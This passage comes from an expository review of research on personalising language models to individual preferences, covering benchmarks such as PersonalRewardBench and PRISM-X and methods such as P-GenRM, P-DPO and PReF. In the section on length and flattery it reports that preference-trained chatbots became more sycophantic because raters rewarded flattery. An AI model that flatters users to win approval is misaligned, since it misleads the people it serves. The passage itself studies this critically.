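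A persona can describe any taste that can be put into words, even one that nobody else shares. In practice, the personas were often fairly general. Ryan and colleagues sorted the personas of the benchmark's 131 Chatbot Arena users into overlapping clusters. "Analytical Depth" had 93 personas and "Structured Information" had 82, while "Humor and Playfulness" had 8. If most users like analytical answers, a persona that mentions this preference mainly describes the average user.

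PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot. To check the personas, GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona and statement seemed to come from the same person. With the largest model, 56.1% of personas matched their own user's statement, and about 46–47% matched a random user's. The personas contained some information specific to the individual, but most of the matches would also have occurred with a random user's statement.

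The past choices seem to have helped more than the persona, at least for the largest model. On the Chatbot Arena part of the benchmark, it scored 56.7% without personal information, 53.7% with the persona alone, and 62.0% with the past choices, with or without the persona. Each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the persona may not have lowered the score.

### Scores borrowed from similar users

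In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that a single fixed persona is too rigid, because the same person may want brief answers while driving and more expressive ones in casual conversation. For each prompt, their model uses three of the user's past choices to write a new persona and a list of weighted criteria, and scores the responses against those criteria. When one user asked for music recommendations, helpfulness and specific suggestions had the most weight. When the same user asked about moral responsibility, the criteria also included philosophical engagement.

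P-GenRM can also borrow from other people. It sorts users into 50 clusters, finds the most similar users in the target person's cluster, and scores the responses as if each of those users were asking. With $m$ scorings based on the person's own history and $n$ based on similar users, the final score is

$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} s_k^{\text{own}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n} s_l^{\text{similar}}$$

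The model always gives the similar users, taken together, as much weight as the person. Under Cronbach's rule, their weight would fall as the person's own history grew. The fixed weight matters less here because the model always uses three past choices, but it would waste information about someone with hundreds of past choices.

P-GenRM can use both a person's own history and information about the cluster they belong to. The clusters are based on preferences instead of age or sex, which may make them more useful for predicting that person's judgments.

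### What PersonalRewardBench measures

Ryan and colleagues tested these methods on PersonalRewardBench, which contains real choices from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. They kept only users with at least five judged pairs, then had a language model remove questions on which reasonable people would agree, such as requests to sort a list of numbers. They then asked five language models to judge every remaining pair and dropped any on which all five agreed. This removed about two thirds of the remaining pairs from Chatbot Arena and over a third of those from PRISM.

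Scores are much lower with the filter than on ordinary benchmarks. Suppose 60 of 100 pairs have an answer that 95% of people prefer, and the other 40 divide people evenly. A pooled model can predict 77% of judgments correctly. If a filter removes the 60 easy pairs, the same model scores 50%. A score of 65% on PersonalRewardBench could be more impressive than 75% on unfiltered data, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

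The table shows results from Zhang and colleagues, who ran the methods on the same 8-billion-parameter model. PAL describes each user as a mixture of a few typical users, and GPO learns from many users how to predict a new user's judgments from a few examples. Standard errors are about 2 points for Chatbot Arena and usually below 1 for PRISM.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judge, no personal information | 56.4% | 52.0% |
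| Same judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| GPO | 57.9% | 57.3% |
| VPL | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| PAL | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| Pooled reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Pooled reward model with SynthesizeMe | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |

The filter removed many of the preferences people share, but clearly not all of them. The pooled reward model receives no information about the user, yet it beats every personalised method except P-GenRM and the method that combines the pooled model with SynthesizeMe. The filter removed pairs on which language models agree, but people evidently share other preferences that those models' judgments didn't reflect, and the pooled model could learn these from human choices.

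It also had far more choices to learn from, because Ryan and colleagues trained it on the unfiltered data, while GPO, VPL and PAL needed users with enough history. They set aside only 23 Chatbot Arena users for training. The low scores of those three methods therefore don't show that personal information is useless or that their designs are bad. The fairest comparison is between the pooled reward model with and without SynthesizeMe, where the differences are within the margin of error.

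P-GenRM's lead over the pooled model is harder to interpret because the two differ in much more than personal information. P-GenRM also writes out its reasoning before it scores, and it was trained in several stages, first on examples written with OpenAI's o3 model and then by reinforcement learning. Comparing it with a version trained the same way but without any user history would show how much the history contributes.

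On Chatbot Arena, the model's accuracy was 59.8% with one past choice from a person, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four, so the history clearly affects its predictions. With one or two choices, it did worse than the pooled reward model, which scored 67.2%. This suggests that it relied too heavily on those few choices, since a model that stayed near the average when it had little evidence should have done at least about as well as the pooled one.

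### Scoring with someone else's history

The effect of similar users can be separated from the effect of scoring several times, because Zhang and colleagues varied the number of scorings of each kind.

| Scorings from own history | Scorings from similar users | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 73.6% | 65.8% |
| 0 | 8 | 66.9% | 57.7% |
| 16 | 0 | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 8 | 75.9% | 68.1% |
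| 32 | 0 | 75.6% | 67.7% |

Adding eight similar users to 16 scorings from the person's own history raised accuracy by 2.0 and 1.4 points. Using 32 scorings from the person's own history, without similar users, did almost as well. Similar users may therefore be a more efficient way to get the same benefit, but the results don't clearly show that they add missing information. Much of the improvement could come from averaging out randomness in what the model writes.

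The first two rows resemble a profile swap. When similar users' histories replaced the person's own, accuracy fell by 6.7 points on Chatbot Arena and 8.1 on PRISM. P-GenRM's predictions therefore depend on whose history it receives, even among people with similar preferences. As with any swap, part of the fall may come from errors introduced by the wrong history. On PRISM, accuracy using only similar users' histories was well below the pooled model's 63.3%.

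Other models pass this kind of test less convincingly. Romanova and colleagues used a model that compresses a user's history into eight vectors, much like a user embedding. In their news task, the history raised accuracy by 9.7 points when it included an article in the same category as the new one, but not otherwise. They also ran a small test on people the model hadn't seen in training, in which it chose tags for movies.

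| History | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 50.0% |
| A similar user's | 50.1% |
| A random user's | 49.6% |
| Hidden | 45.1% |

The model did better with a history than without one, but whose history it was made hardly any difference. This was a single training run on a task with correct answers, so it is little evidence about taste. It does show that adding a history can increase accuracy for reasons almost unrelated to the person.

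### When the user didn't choose the preferred response

Personalized RewardBench is a different benchmark from PersonalRewardBench. Ma and colleagues took its questions from LaMP-QA, a dataset built from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Zhang and colleagues say each question came with a detailed account of what the person asking it wanted to know. Language models extracted criteria from these accounts, and annotators checked them.

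The response that Gemini-3-Flash wrote to meet the criteria is labelled as preferred, but the people who asked the questions never saw either response. Instead, five annotators rated the responses against the criteria on a five-point scale. The preferred responses averaged between 4.8 and 4.9, and the rejected ones about 1.5. The labels are therefore a good guide to which response meets the written criteria, but it is an assumption that the user would have chosen that response.

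The benchmark also has only one question per user, so it can't show whether a preference recurs. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compares PReF, VPL, SynthesizeMe and three other methods on a set of reviews rather than on LaMP-QA, because each LaMP-QA question belongs to a different user and none of those users has supplied preference labels.

The best score without user information was under 76%, compared with 98–99% with the criteria. Ma and colleagues attribute this gap to personal preferences. Some of the accuracy without user information may come from style. A simple classifier given only how often each response used common words such as "the" and "of" picked the preferred response 61–65% of the time. Ma and colleagues consider this low enough to rule out a shortcut, but some full reward models scored no higher, and guessing would give 50%.

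A user's profile consisted of up to ten earlier posts, chosen for relevance to the question. Adding the raw profile made ordinary reward models less accurate. When a separate model first used the posts to predict the user's criteria, accuracy recovered and often exceeded its original level. The posts therefore contained useful information that the reward models couldn't extract by themselves.

Ma and colleagues also trained five kinds of reward model with and without a summary of the user. The summary improved 12 of 15 results with an 8-billion-parameter model, but only 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter model. The largest gain, 7.4 points, was for a version of PAL that had scored below chance without the summary. These comparisons may understate the value of personal information, because some versions without the summary still received other details about the user.

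A benchmark of reward models should also predict which ones are useful for improving a chatbot. Ma and colleagues tested this with six reward models. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting answers was 0.26 when the reward model selected the best of 16 answers, and 0.37 when they used it for training. Both correlations were higher than those for PersonalRewardBench. With only six models, however, correlations of this size often arise by chance. The model with the lowest benchmark accuracy came second in both tests.

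A language model again judged the quality of those answers by whether they met the criteria. Even people find it difficult to judge personalisation on someone else's behalf. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that trained annotators agreed only moderately about the quality of personalised responses. Reward models trained to predict such ratings reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with them, similar to strong language models such as GPT-5.4. The study concludes that, ideally, the person for whom a response was personalised should judge it.

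## What personal data adds when real people are the test

Few personalisation studies have asked users whether a model trained on their own ratings suits them better than one trained on everybody's. PRISM-X went back to people whose ratings make up the PRISM dataset and asked them.

Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM in November and December 2023 from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries. Participants first answered a survey about their background, wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave, and rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity. Nearly all then held about six conversations, some on any topic they liked, some on their values and some on a controversial subject. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from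 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. The researchers told the models to keep their answers to 50 words, to limit how much length affected the ratings.

The ratings suggest that people want different things. In the American sample, even the most popular model would be a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when shown with three others. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked, in nearly the same words, whether God exists, and their preferences still differed. But some of this disagreement may be noise or reflect differences between the answers participants saw.

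### How P-DPO learns a person's preferences

The personalised model in PRISM-X uses a method called P-DPO, which builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model. It gets the score of an answer from the chatbot itself, by comparing how likely the chatbot is to write that answer now with how likely it was before training:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

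Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the chatbot gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_0$ is the same probability before training, and $\beta$ is a constant that limits how far training moves the chatbot from its original probabilities. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the answer a person preferred and halved that of the one they rejected. With $\beta = 0.5$, the scores are 0.35 and −0.35. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap of 0.69 into a 67% chance that the person would choose the answer they did. Like the training of an ordinary reward model, this training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, but it does so by adjusting the chatbot itself.

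P-DPO adds a code for the user, placed ahead of the prompt. The code takes up as much room as ten word-pieces, but it consists of numbers that training sets directly. Each user's code is a weighted mix of components that all users share, which resembles PReF's weighted sum of base reward functions. If $\ell(u)$ is the DPO penalty when the chatbot receives the code of user $u$, and $u_0$ is a generic code, P-DPO minimises

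$$\alpha\,\ell(u) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell(u_0)$$

The second term teaches the chatbot what people generally prefer, and the generic code gives it a default for strangers. If the individual codes captured nothing useful, the chatbot should behave much like one trained on pooled preferences.

### Four models compared blind

In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues had 530 returning PRISM participants each talk to four models side by side, without knowing which was which. The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The pooled model was the same model trained on the PRISM ratings with DPO, and the personalised model was trained on them with P-DPO instead. The prompted model was a Llama model with no extra training that received information about the user in its prompt. For some participants the prompt included only demographics, and for others it also included a summary of their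 earlier conversations and ratings.

Participants chose the best of the four opening answers, continued all four conversations for at least two minutes, and then ranked and rated the models. They did this for each of PRISM's three kinds of conversation and for a new one about emotional wellbeing. The table shows ratings on a 100-point scale relative to the generic model.

| Model | Chosen first | Rating relative to generic | Characters in first answer |
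|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 | 355 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | 355 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 | 306 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | 262 |

The pooled model had about two thirds of the personalised model's advantage in first choices and three quarters of its advantage in ratings. People rated the personalised model 1.46 points higher than the pooled one, and in the full rankings they placed it higher 51% of the time (95% interval 49% to 53%).

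Even the lead of 1.46 points is uncertain. Technical failures affected 6.7% of conversations, and the pooled model failed most often. Kirk and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but their appendix also reports the lead without the affected data. It falls to 0.9 points without the failed conversations, to 0.7 without any trial that contained a failure, and to 0.4 without any participant who experienced one. The margin of error on such differences is probably around 1.3 to 1.5 points. The lead in first choices is more stable. The odds of choosing the personalised model were about 12% higher than those of choosing the pooled model, and this difference remained when the researchers dropped the affected trials or participants.

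The experiment also never had participants talk to the personalised model with another participant's code or with the generic one, so some of the model's small lead could come from its different training method rather than knowledge of the user.

Kirk and colleagues attribute the small gap partly to what the pooled model could infer about people from their prompts, if they wrote about the same topics and in the same style as two years earlier. Changing tastes seem a less likely explanation, since 92% of participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave still represented their preferences. However, people's ratings can change even when their stated preferences stay the same.

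### Length and flattery

Much of both trained models' advantage came from writing longer answers. Each extra 100 characters in an opening answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. At that rate, the 49 extra characters in the trained models' answers would raise their odds by about 25%. The observed increases were 31% for the pooled model and 46% for the personalised one.

Kirk and colleagues note that the personalised model still beat the generic model after they adjusted for length, and suggest that it had learned personal preferences beyond a taste for longer text. But that comparison can't separate personal preferences from shared ones, because the pooled model also kept a lead over the generic model in ratings and rankings. After the adjustment, the personalised and pooled models were equally likely to rank first, and their ratings differed by only 0.7 points. In first choices,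 however, the personalised model kept a small advantage over the generic one, while the pooled model's disappeared. Adjusting for length may also remove some real personalisation, because people disagree about how long an answer should be.

The prompted model did poorly in first choices almost entirely because its answers were short. The study also used small open models and simple prompts, so its results provide little evidence about how well the memory features of leading chatbots work.

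Training on preferences also changed how the models behaved. GPT-5.4 graded the conversations on ten-point scales, and the trained models scored 0.50 higher than the others for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), 0.63 higher for behaving like a friend and 0.46 higher for giving specific, tailored content. People gave higher ratings to conversations with more of each quality. Among conversations of equal length, each additional point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.3 points higher, and each point of specificity with one 4.9 points higher. The pooled model learned these preferences without information about who each person was, because they are widely shared. Both kinds of training can therefore make a chatbot more flattering, and Kirk and colleagues worry about the effects over months or years, which their short sessions couldn't measure.

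### Which personal data people are willing to share

After the conversations, participants rated six ways of personalising an AI for usefulness, comfort and control. Kirk and colleagues call a method active if users deliberately supply the information and passive if the system infers it. Active methods averaged 74.2 out of 100 and passive ones 52.5.

| Source of information | Type | Average acceptability |
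|---|---|---|
| Instructions the user writes | Active | 76 |
| The user's ratings of answers | Active | 73 |
| Full chat history | Passive | 64 |
| Demographics | Passive | 61 |
| Mood, personality or mental health | Passive | 50 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements | Passive | 36 |

P-DPO learns from ratings, which people find nearly as acceptable as written instructions. But ratings take effort, and the model has little data on users who give only a few. Chat histories accumulate without effort, but people were less comfortable with them and felt they had less control.

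### Simulated participants

Developers often test personalisation on simulated users because experiments like this one are slow and expensive. Kirk and colleagues checked what results simulated users would have given. They gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, self-description and wishes for an AI, and asked it to rank the four models as that person. Before ranking them, GPT-4o read the person's real conversations in one version and held its own conversations with the models in the other.

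They estimated how strongly real people and simulated users preferred each model overall. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.99 when the simulator read real conversations and at 0.98 when it held its own conversations. These correlations are less impressive than they look because they rest on only four models, and the version that read real conversations ranked the pooled model first. Still, both simulations correctly showed that the two trained models beat the other two.

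The researchers compared individual rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and guessing gives 0 on average.

| Prediction of a participant's ranking | Kendall's tau | Pairs ordered correctly | Favourite model identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator that read the person's conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
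| Simulator that held its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| Participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |

The last row compares a person's ranking with the ranking implied by the same person's ratings a few moments later. It measures consistency within one sitting, and agreement after several weeks would probably be lower.

With the models as items, the simulators had high normative accuracy and low distinctive accuracy. Their distinctive accuracy is even lower than a tau of 0.22 suggests, because a predictor can get a positive tau just by knowing the average. The win rates between the models imply that predicting the same ranking for every participant (personalised, pooled, generic, prompted) would order about 59% of pairs correctly, for a tau of about 0.18. The simulator that read the real conversations did slightly better than that, and the simulator that held its own conversations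 did worse.

The first simulator was more clearly ahead at identifying the favourite. It was right 40% of the time, compared with about 31% for always naming the personalised model. But its input included the conversations, so it could detect when a model had given a generally poor answer or when the participant sounded annoyed. Running it again with another participant's profile would show whether the profile helped.

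Some of the individual errors came from the order of the models in the prompt, not from personality. The simulator that held its own conversations ranked the first model in its prompt best 44.9% of the time and the last one best only 7.2%, while real participants showed only a mild preference for one position. Because the researchers shuffled the order, this bias averaged out over 1,855 trials and left the overall ranking intact, but it distorted many individual rankings. Averaging the simulator's answers over several orders would probably raise its tau.

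### What people say they want and what they reward

A person's stated preferences are what they say they want, and their revealed preferences are what a researcher infers from their choices or ratings. (Kirk and colleagues prefer the term "contextual preferences" for ratings of AI responses, because economists use "revealed preference" for a set of assumptions about how choices reflect preferences.) Kirk and colleagues found that the importance people gave a quality in a survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for liking an answer.

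Chen and colleagues studied this gap in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, using the first-turn ratings from PRISM. They estimated how strongly twelve features of each answer's text affected its rating. Length had the largest effect. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation scored 5.6 points higher, although the survey had no question about length. Answers more relevant to the prompt also scored higher, and refusals scored lower.

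Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who said a quality mattered to them rewarded it more. They first measured each quality from the answer's text, for example by counting numbers and names to measure factuality. On average across seven qualities, people who gave a quality higher priority did not detectably reward its text measure more. They then instead used other participants' opinions of the model that had written the answer. People who cared more about factuality did give higher ratings to models that others found factual, and similar links appeared for most of the other qualities. The link vanished when they paired each priority with the wrong quality.

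So the survey answers did contain information about individuals, but they described qualities people perceive, which counting numbers and names measures poorly. They also leave out much of what distinguishes one user from another. Nearly everyone rated factual, helpful and well-written answers as important, with averages of 87 to 90 out of 100, so a developer who reads that a user wants accurate answers mostly learns what the average person wants.

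Specific complaints were more useful. People who had asked for shorter answers in their written feedback on other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who had asked for longer answers gave it more. This also held when Chen and colleagues used only feedback from earlier conversations. People's relative priorities in the survey added no detectable information about how they would weigh length.

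### Predicting which answer a person will prefer

Chen and colleagues next predicted how participants would order the answers in conversations held out from training. The pooled baseline, which used the text features, the model that wrote each answer and the answer's position on the screen, ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. They then added one source of personal information at a time.

| Change to the pooled baseline | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
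|---|---|---|
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Survey priorities, linked to text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Person's own feature weights, from other conversations | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Survey priorities, linked to others' opinions of the models | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Person's liking for particular models | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Requests in written feedback | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
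| More flexible pooled model, no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

A gain of 0.13 percentage points means one more correct pair in about 770, while the more flexible pooled model gets one more right in 90. The twelve comparisons were not corrected for multiple testing, so even the best personal result could be luck.

Adding demographics made the predictions worse, even though the researchers limited how far the extra information could move them. Presumably the model learned chance differences between groups and applied them to new people, which is the error Cronbach's rule is meant to prevent.

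Personal feature weights reduced the squared error of the predicted ratings by 2.1 squared points, but such a reduction can leave the order of the answers unchanged. Suppose one answer beats another by 20 points for the average person and by 30 for a particular user. A personal adjustment that raises the predicted gap from 20 to 22 cuts the squared error in the gap from 100 to 64, but the same answer still comes first. Adjustments based on a few conversations are usually too small to reverse the order. The reduction of 2.1 is also small because squared errors on a 100-point scale are probably in the hundreds.

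### Stable differences that six conversations can't measure

Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how people weigh several features, most clearly length, which suggests that the small gains don't simply mean people want much the same things. The average weight on length was 0.23, and the stable differences between people had a standard deviation of 0.17, both in units of a person's typical spread of ratings. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers. Weights also varied from one conversation to another, and for length this variation was as large as the stable differences between people.

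Each person's weights are hard to estimate. The median participant held six conversations, with up to four rated answers in each opening turn. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates correlated at an average of only 0.021. This is consistent with the stable differences, because simulated participants whose weights varied as much as the researchers' model implied also produced correlations of 0.044 or less. Doubling the stable differences in the simulation raised the correlation to 0.133 at most.

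These simulations give a rough idea of how much data would be enough. For length, a correlation of 0.044 between halves of three conversations each implies that an estimate from all six should move only about 8% of the way from the average weight toward the person's own. If noise shrinks in proportion to the number of conversations, moving halfway would require about 65 conversations, though a better estimation method could need fewer. When Chen and colleagues predicted each conversation only from earlier ones, having a few more earlier conversations did not clearly increase the gains.

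We can also estimate how much a model would gain by knowing everyone's stable weights exactly. The square of 0.17 is about 0.03, so differences in the weight on length account for about 3% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding up the other features brings the total to about 8%, which is probably too high because the features overlap. The pooled features explained 25.6%. If predicted and actual ratings correlate at $R$ and follow a normal distribution, the share of pairs in the right order is

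$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin R}{\pi}$$

With 25.6% of the variation explained, $R$ is 0.51 and the formula gives an accuracy of 67%, close to the actual 65.8%. Explaining another 8% of the variation would raise accuracy by a little under 3 points, and knowing only the weights on length would raise it by about 1. With estimates as noisy as those from six conversations, the expected gain is less than 0.2 points, which the study could easily have missed.

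Having too few observations per person is therefore enough to explain why personal weights didn't help. But even perfect knowledge of the weights would add only a few points. People may differ more over qualities the twelve features don't capture, such as whether an answer about abortion takes a side.

The answers may have hidden some differences in taste. The median answer had only 57 words, so people who prefer long answers and people who prefer short ones had little to disagree about. Many answers were also plainly defective by current standards. About 13% stopped mid-sentence, which people generally dislike, so a pooled model could get many pairs right by spotting poor answers. Later in each conversation, participants compared two answers from the same model, and the average weights from the first turn ordered only 54.8% of those pairs correctly. Individual taste might matter more when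 the answers are similar in quality, but so would noise.

I doubt that a better algorithm alone would turn six short conversations into a good model of a person, though it might extract more from the same data. Very different methods have all found small gains. Chen and colleagues mostly used linear models of simple text features, and PRISM-X used a small language model. The more elaborate methods in the previous section didn't find much more in PRISM. VRF and P-GenRM beat their pooled baselines by 1.7 and 2.0 points, and part of each lead may have come from something other than knowledge of the user.

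### Why PReF reports larger gains

Shenfeld and colleagues, also using PRISM, reported a much larger gain from personalisation. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, their method, PReF, predicted preferences 10–15% better than a standard pooled reward model. When they used PReF to choose responses, its choices beat the original model's responses 76.7% of the time after five answers from the user and 80.2% after ten.

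But the users in that test were language models playing the PRISM participants, and the simulated rankings in PRISM-X matched real people's rankings poorly. PReF's result shows that it can quickly learn the tastes of simulated users, which is much easier than learning those of the people they imitate.

The measures differ too. The 10–15% improvement is in AUC, not in percentage points of pairwise accuracy. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair in which the user preferred the first response than to one in which the user preferred the second. The 80.2% is a win rate judged by a language model, and it depends on the quality of the new responses as well as on how well the reward model predicts choices. A small improvement in prediction can produce a large win rate if the system uses the scores to pick or shape a response that the judge rates much higher.

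The largest difference may be the choice of opponent, as the next table suggests. Each win rate is for a personalised model.

| Study | Who judged | Opponent | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF on PRISM, ten answers per user | Language model | Original model | 80.2% |
| PReF with volunteers | 28 people | Default GPT-4o | 67% |
| PRISM-X | 530 people | Generic model | 59% |
| PRISM-X | 530 people | Pooled model | 51% |

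P-DPO also clearly outperforms the generic model, but nearly all of its advantage disappears when it is compared with a model trained on the same ratings without information about who gave them. PReF's volunteers never compared its answers with those of such a model. The simulated tests did include a pooled reward model, and PReF's win rate was about 10 points higher than that model's on PRISM and more than 25 points higher on users designed to have contrasting tastes.

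PReF's volunteers may still have benefited from more recent and more comparable data than PRISM-X had. PReF adapted to 15 choices they had made earlier in the same session, while P-DPO relied on ratings nearly two years old. The volunteers also chose between responses to a fixed set of prompts, which makes it easier to compare people's tastes than when everyone writes their own prompts.

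## Which kind of accuracy a use requires

Whether a small gain from personal data matters depends on what the predictions are for. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer to some question and 40% prefer a long one. A company choosing one default style only needs to know that short answers are more popular. A researcher using a language model in place of a survey needs the 60–40 split, but not each person's preference. An assistant answering a particular user needs a prediction of that user's preference.

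A model that suits one of these purposes can be bad for another. Suppose 60% of people choose "short" and 40% choose "long". A simulator that picks "short" for a random 60% of people and "long" for the rest reproduces the split exactly, but is right about an individual only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Picking "short" for everyone is right 60% of the time but predicts no disagreement. Similarly, a developer could have used the simulated participants in Kirk and colleagues' experiment to find out which chatbots were generally more popular, but not to reliably predict which one a given participant would like.

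Modeling a person's preferences well therefore means different things for different uses. An assistant acting for one user needs to predict both the average judgment and how that user differs from it, but the differences matter only when they are large enough to change what the assistant should do.

### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that fitting a model to the average preference treats the variation between people as noise. Some of that variation is noise, but more than half of it was stable in Twin-2K-500. The paper defines three ways a model could reflect the variation instead. Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat.

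An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. A steerably pluralistic model gives the answer that follows from a specified perspective, such as Buddhism or utilitarianism. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a given population does, so if 80% of the population thinks eating meat is fine, it gives that answer 80% of the time.

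These goals require different information. For Overton pluralism, the model has to identify which answers have enough support, but not who holds them. This suits cases where an assistant has no way to determine a user's views. However, the responses are longer, and a badly chosen range of answers can make a fringe view look like a serious rival. Distributional pluralism requires the model to give each answer as often as people hold it, which is similar to the distributional fidelity that Ahn and colleagues measure. It suits simulated surveys, but it would be an odd way to give advice, because the answer a user received would depend on chance. Sorensen and colleagues also point out that a harmful opinion would appear as often as people hold it.

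*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism in which the model is steered toward the user's values. But steering toward a group and steering toward a person require different kinds of accuracy. A model needs only group averages to give the typical Buddhist answer, and it may still be wrong about a particular Buddhist. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined attributes can stereotype the people they are supposed to represent.

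*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that anyone who claims a model is pluralistic state whether success is defined by the judgments of a whole population, a country or a subgroup. For a personal assistant, success would have to be defined by the individual user's judgments, and a good score for any of those groups doesn't guarantee a good score for that user.

### The argument for defaulting to the average

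Cronbach's rule about how far to differentiate suggests an argument against personalisation:

1. Treating people differently on weak evidence makes predictions worse.
2. AI systems have only weak evidence about individual users.
3. Therefore AI systems should treat users alike.

Cronbach came close to this conclusion when he wrote that a judge with inadequate cues should "treat people as if they were very nearly alike".

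The first premise is true only of predictions that differ too much from person to person. Weak evidence still justifies predicting small differences, and predicting none is best only when predicted and real departures are uncorrelated.

Small adjustments can still change what an assistant does. Suppose people's preferences for response $a$ over $b$ follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that a model's predicted departures from the average correlate 0.4 with the real ones and have a standard deviation of 0.4, the value given by Cronbach's rule. If the average person prefers $a$ by 1 point, 16% of people prefer $b$, but the model will predict $b$ for 0.6%. If the average person prefers $a$ by 0.2 points, 42% prefer $b$ and the model will predict $b$ for 31%. A well-adjusted personalised model therefore predicts the same choice for nearly everyone when most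 people agree, and varies its predictions more when opinion is divided.

That assumes the developer knows the correlation. A developer who thinks it is 0.4 when it is 0.1 will make the predictions vary too much, and they will be less accurate than the average. When nobody has measured how well a system distinguishes between users, using the average is safer.

The second premise fits most experiments so far, but it describes the evidence developers have used more than the evidence they could get. In Twin-2K-500, people's own earlier answers recovered about six times as much of the stable signal on particular questions as the language model did. The strength of the evidence also depends on the topic. An assistant may have no evidence of what a user finds funny but excellent evidence that the user wants British spelling.

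Correcting both premises weakens the conclusion. A system should stay close to the average on questions where it has little evidence about the user, but that doesn't require giving everybody the same assistant.

### What the average costs

Even where the average minimises total error, it distributes the error unevenly. Take someone whose preference is $d$ standard deviations from the average. If predictions have spread $s$ and correlate at $r$ with the real preferences, whose standard deviation is 1, this person's expected squared error is

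$$(1-rs)^2 d^2 + s^2(1-r^2)$$

The table shows the result for a correlation of 0.4.

| Person's distance from the average | Same prediction for everyone | Recommended spread (0.4) | Full spread (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.96 | 2.28 |
| 3 | 9.00 | 6.48 | 4.08 |
| **Mean over everyone** | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.20 |

Predictions with the full spread are the least accurate overall but the most accurate for people with very unusual preferences. Cronbach's rule makes larger errors for those people and smaller errors for everybody else, which reduces the total error because many more people are near the average. If the same people are unusual on question after question, perhaps because they belong to a small religious community, they will get the larger errors every time, which may be unfair even if it minimises total error.

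A simpler way to help such users is to ask them what they want. Participants in PRISM-X found written instructions the most acceptable way to personalise an AI, and one sentence from the user can be more informative than a lot of inference. Asking works best for preferences that come up often and people can put into words, such as how formal a reply should be. It works less well when nearly everyone gives the same answer ("be accurate"), or when users can't foresee the situation where their preference will matter.

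Cronbach also assumed that squared error reflects how bad a mistake is, but the harm can depend on the mistake's direction. Suppose that 95% of users would slightly enjoy a joke in a reply about illness, which we count as a benefit of 1, and that it would hurt the other 5%, which we count as a harm of 30. The average effect is 0.95 − 1.5 = −0.55, so the assistant shouldn't joke with anyone, although nearly everyone would like it to. If a user's earlier messages reduce the chance of hurt from 5% to 2%, the average effect becomes 0.98 − 0.6 = +0.38, and the assistant should make the joke. The best guess was always that this user would enjoy it, so the new evidence didn't affect accuracy, but it changed what the assistant should do.

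### Two assistants with the same score

If 80% of users over 50 prefer formal replies and 80% of younger users prefer casual ones, an assistant that chooses a style based on age will be right about 80% of users. An assistant that instead uses each user's latest choice between a formal and a casual reply will also be right about 80% of users, if that choice matches the user's settled preference 80% of the time.

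| | Assistant that uses age | Assistant that uses the latest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Users typical of their age | 100% | 80% |
| Users atypical of their age | 0% | 80% |
| **All users** | 80% | 80% |

The assistant that uses age makes all its mistakes on the same fifth of users, no matter how long they use it. The other assistant can improve to about 90% accuracy by following the majority of the last three choices instead of the latest one.

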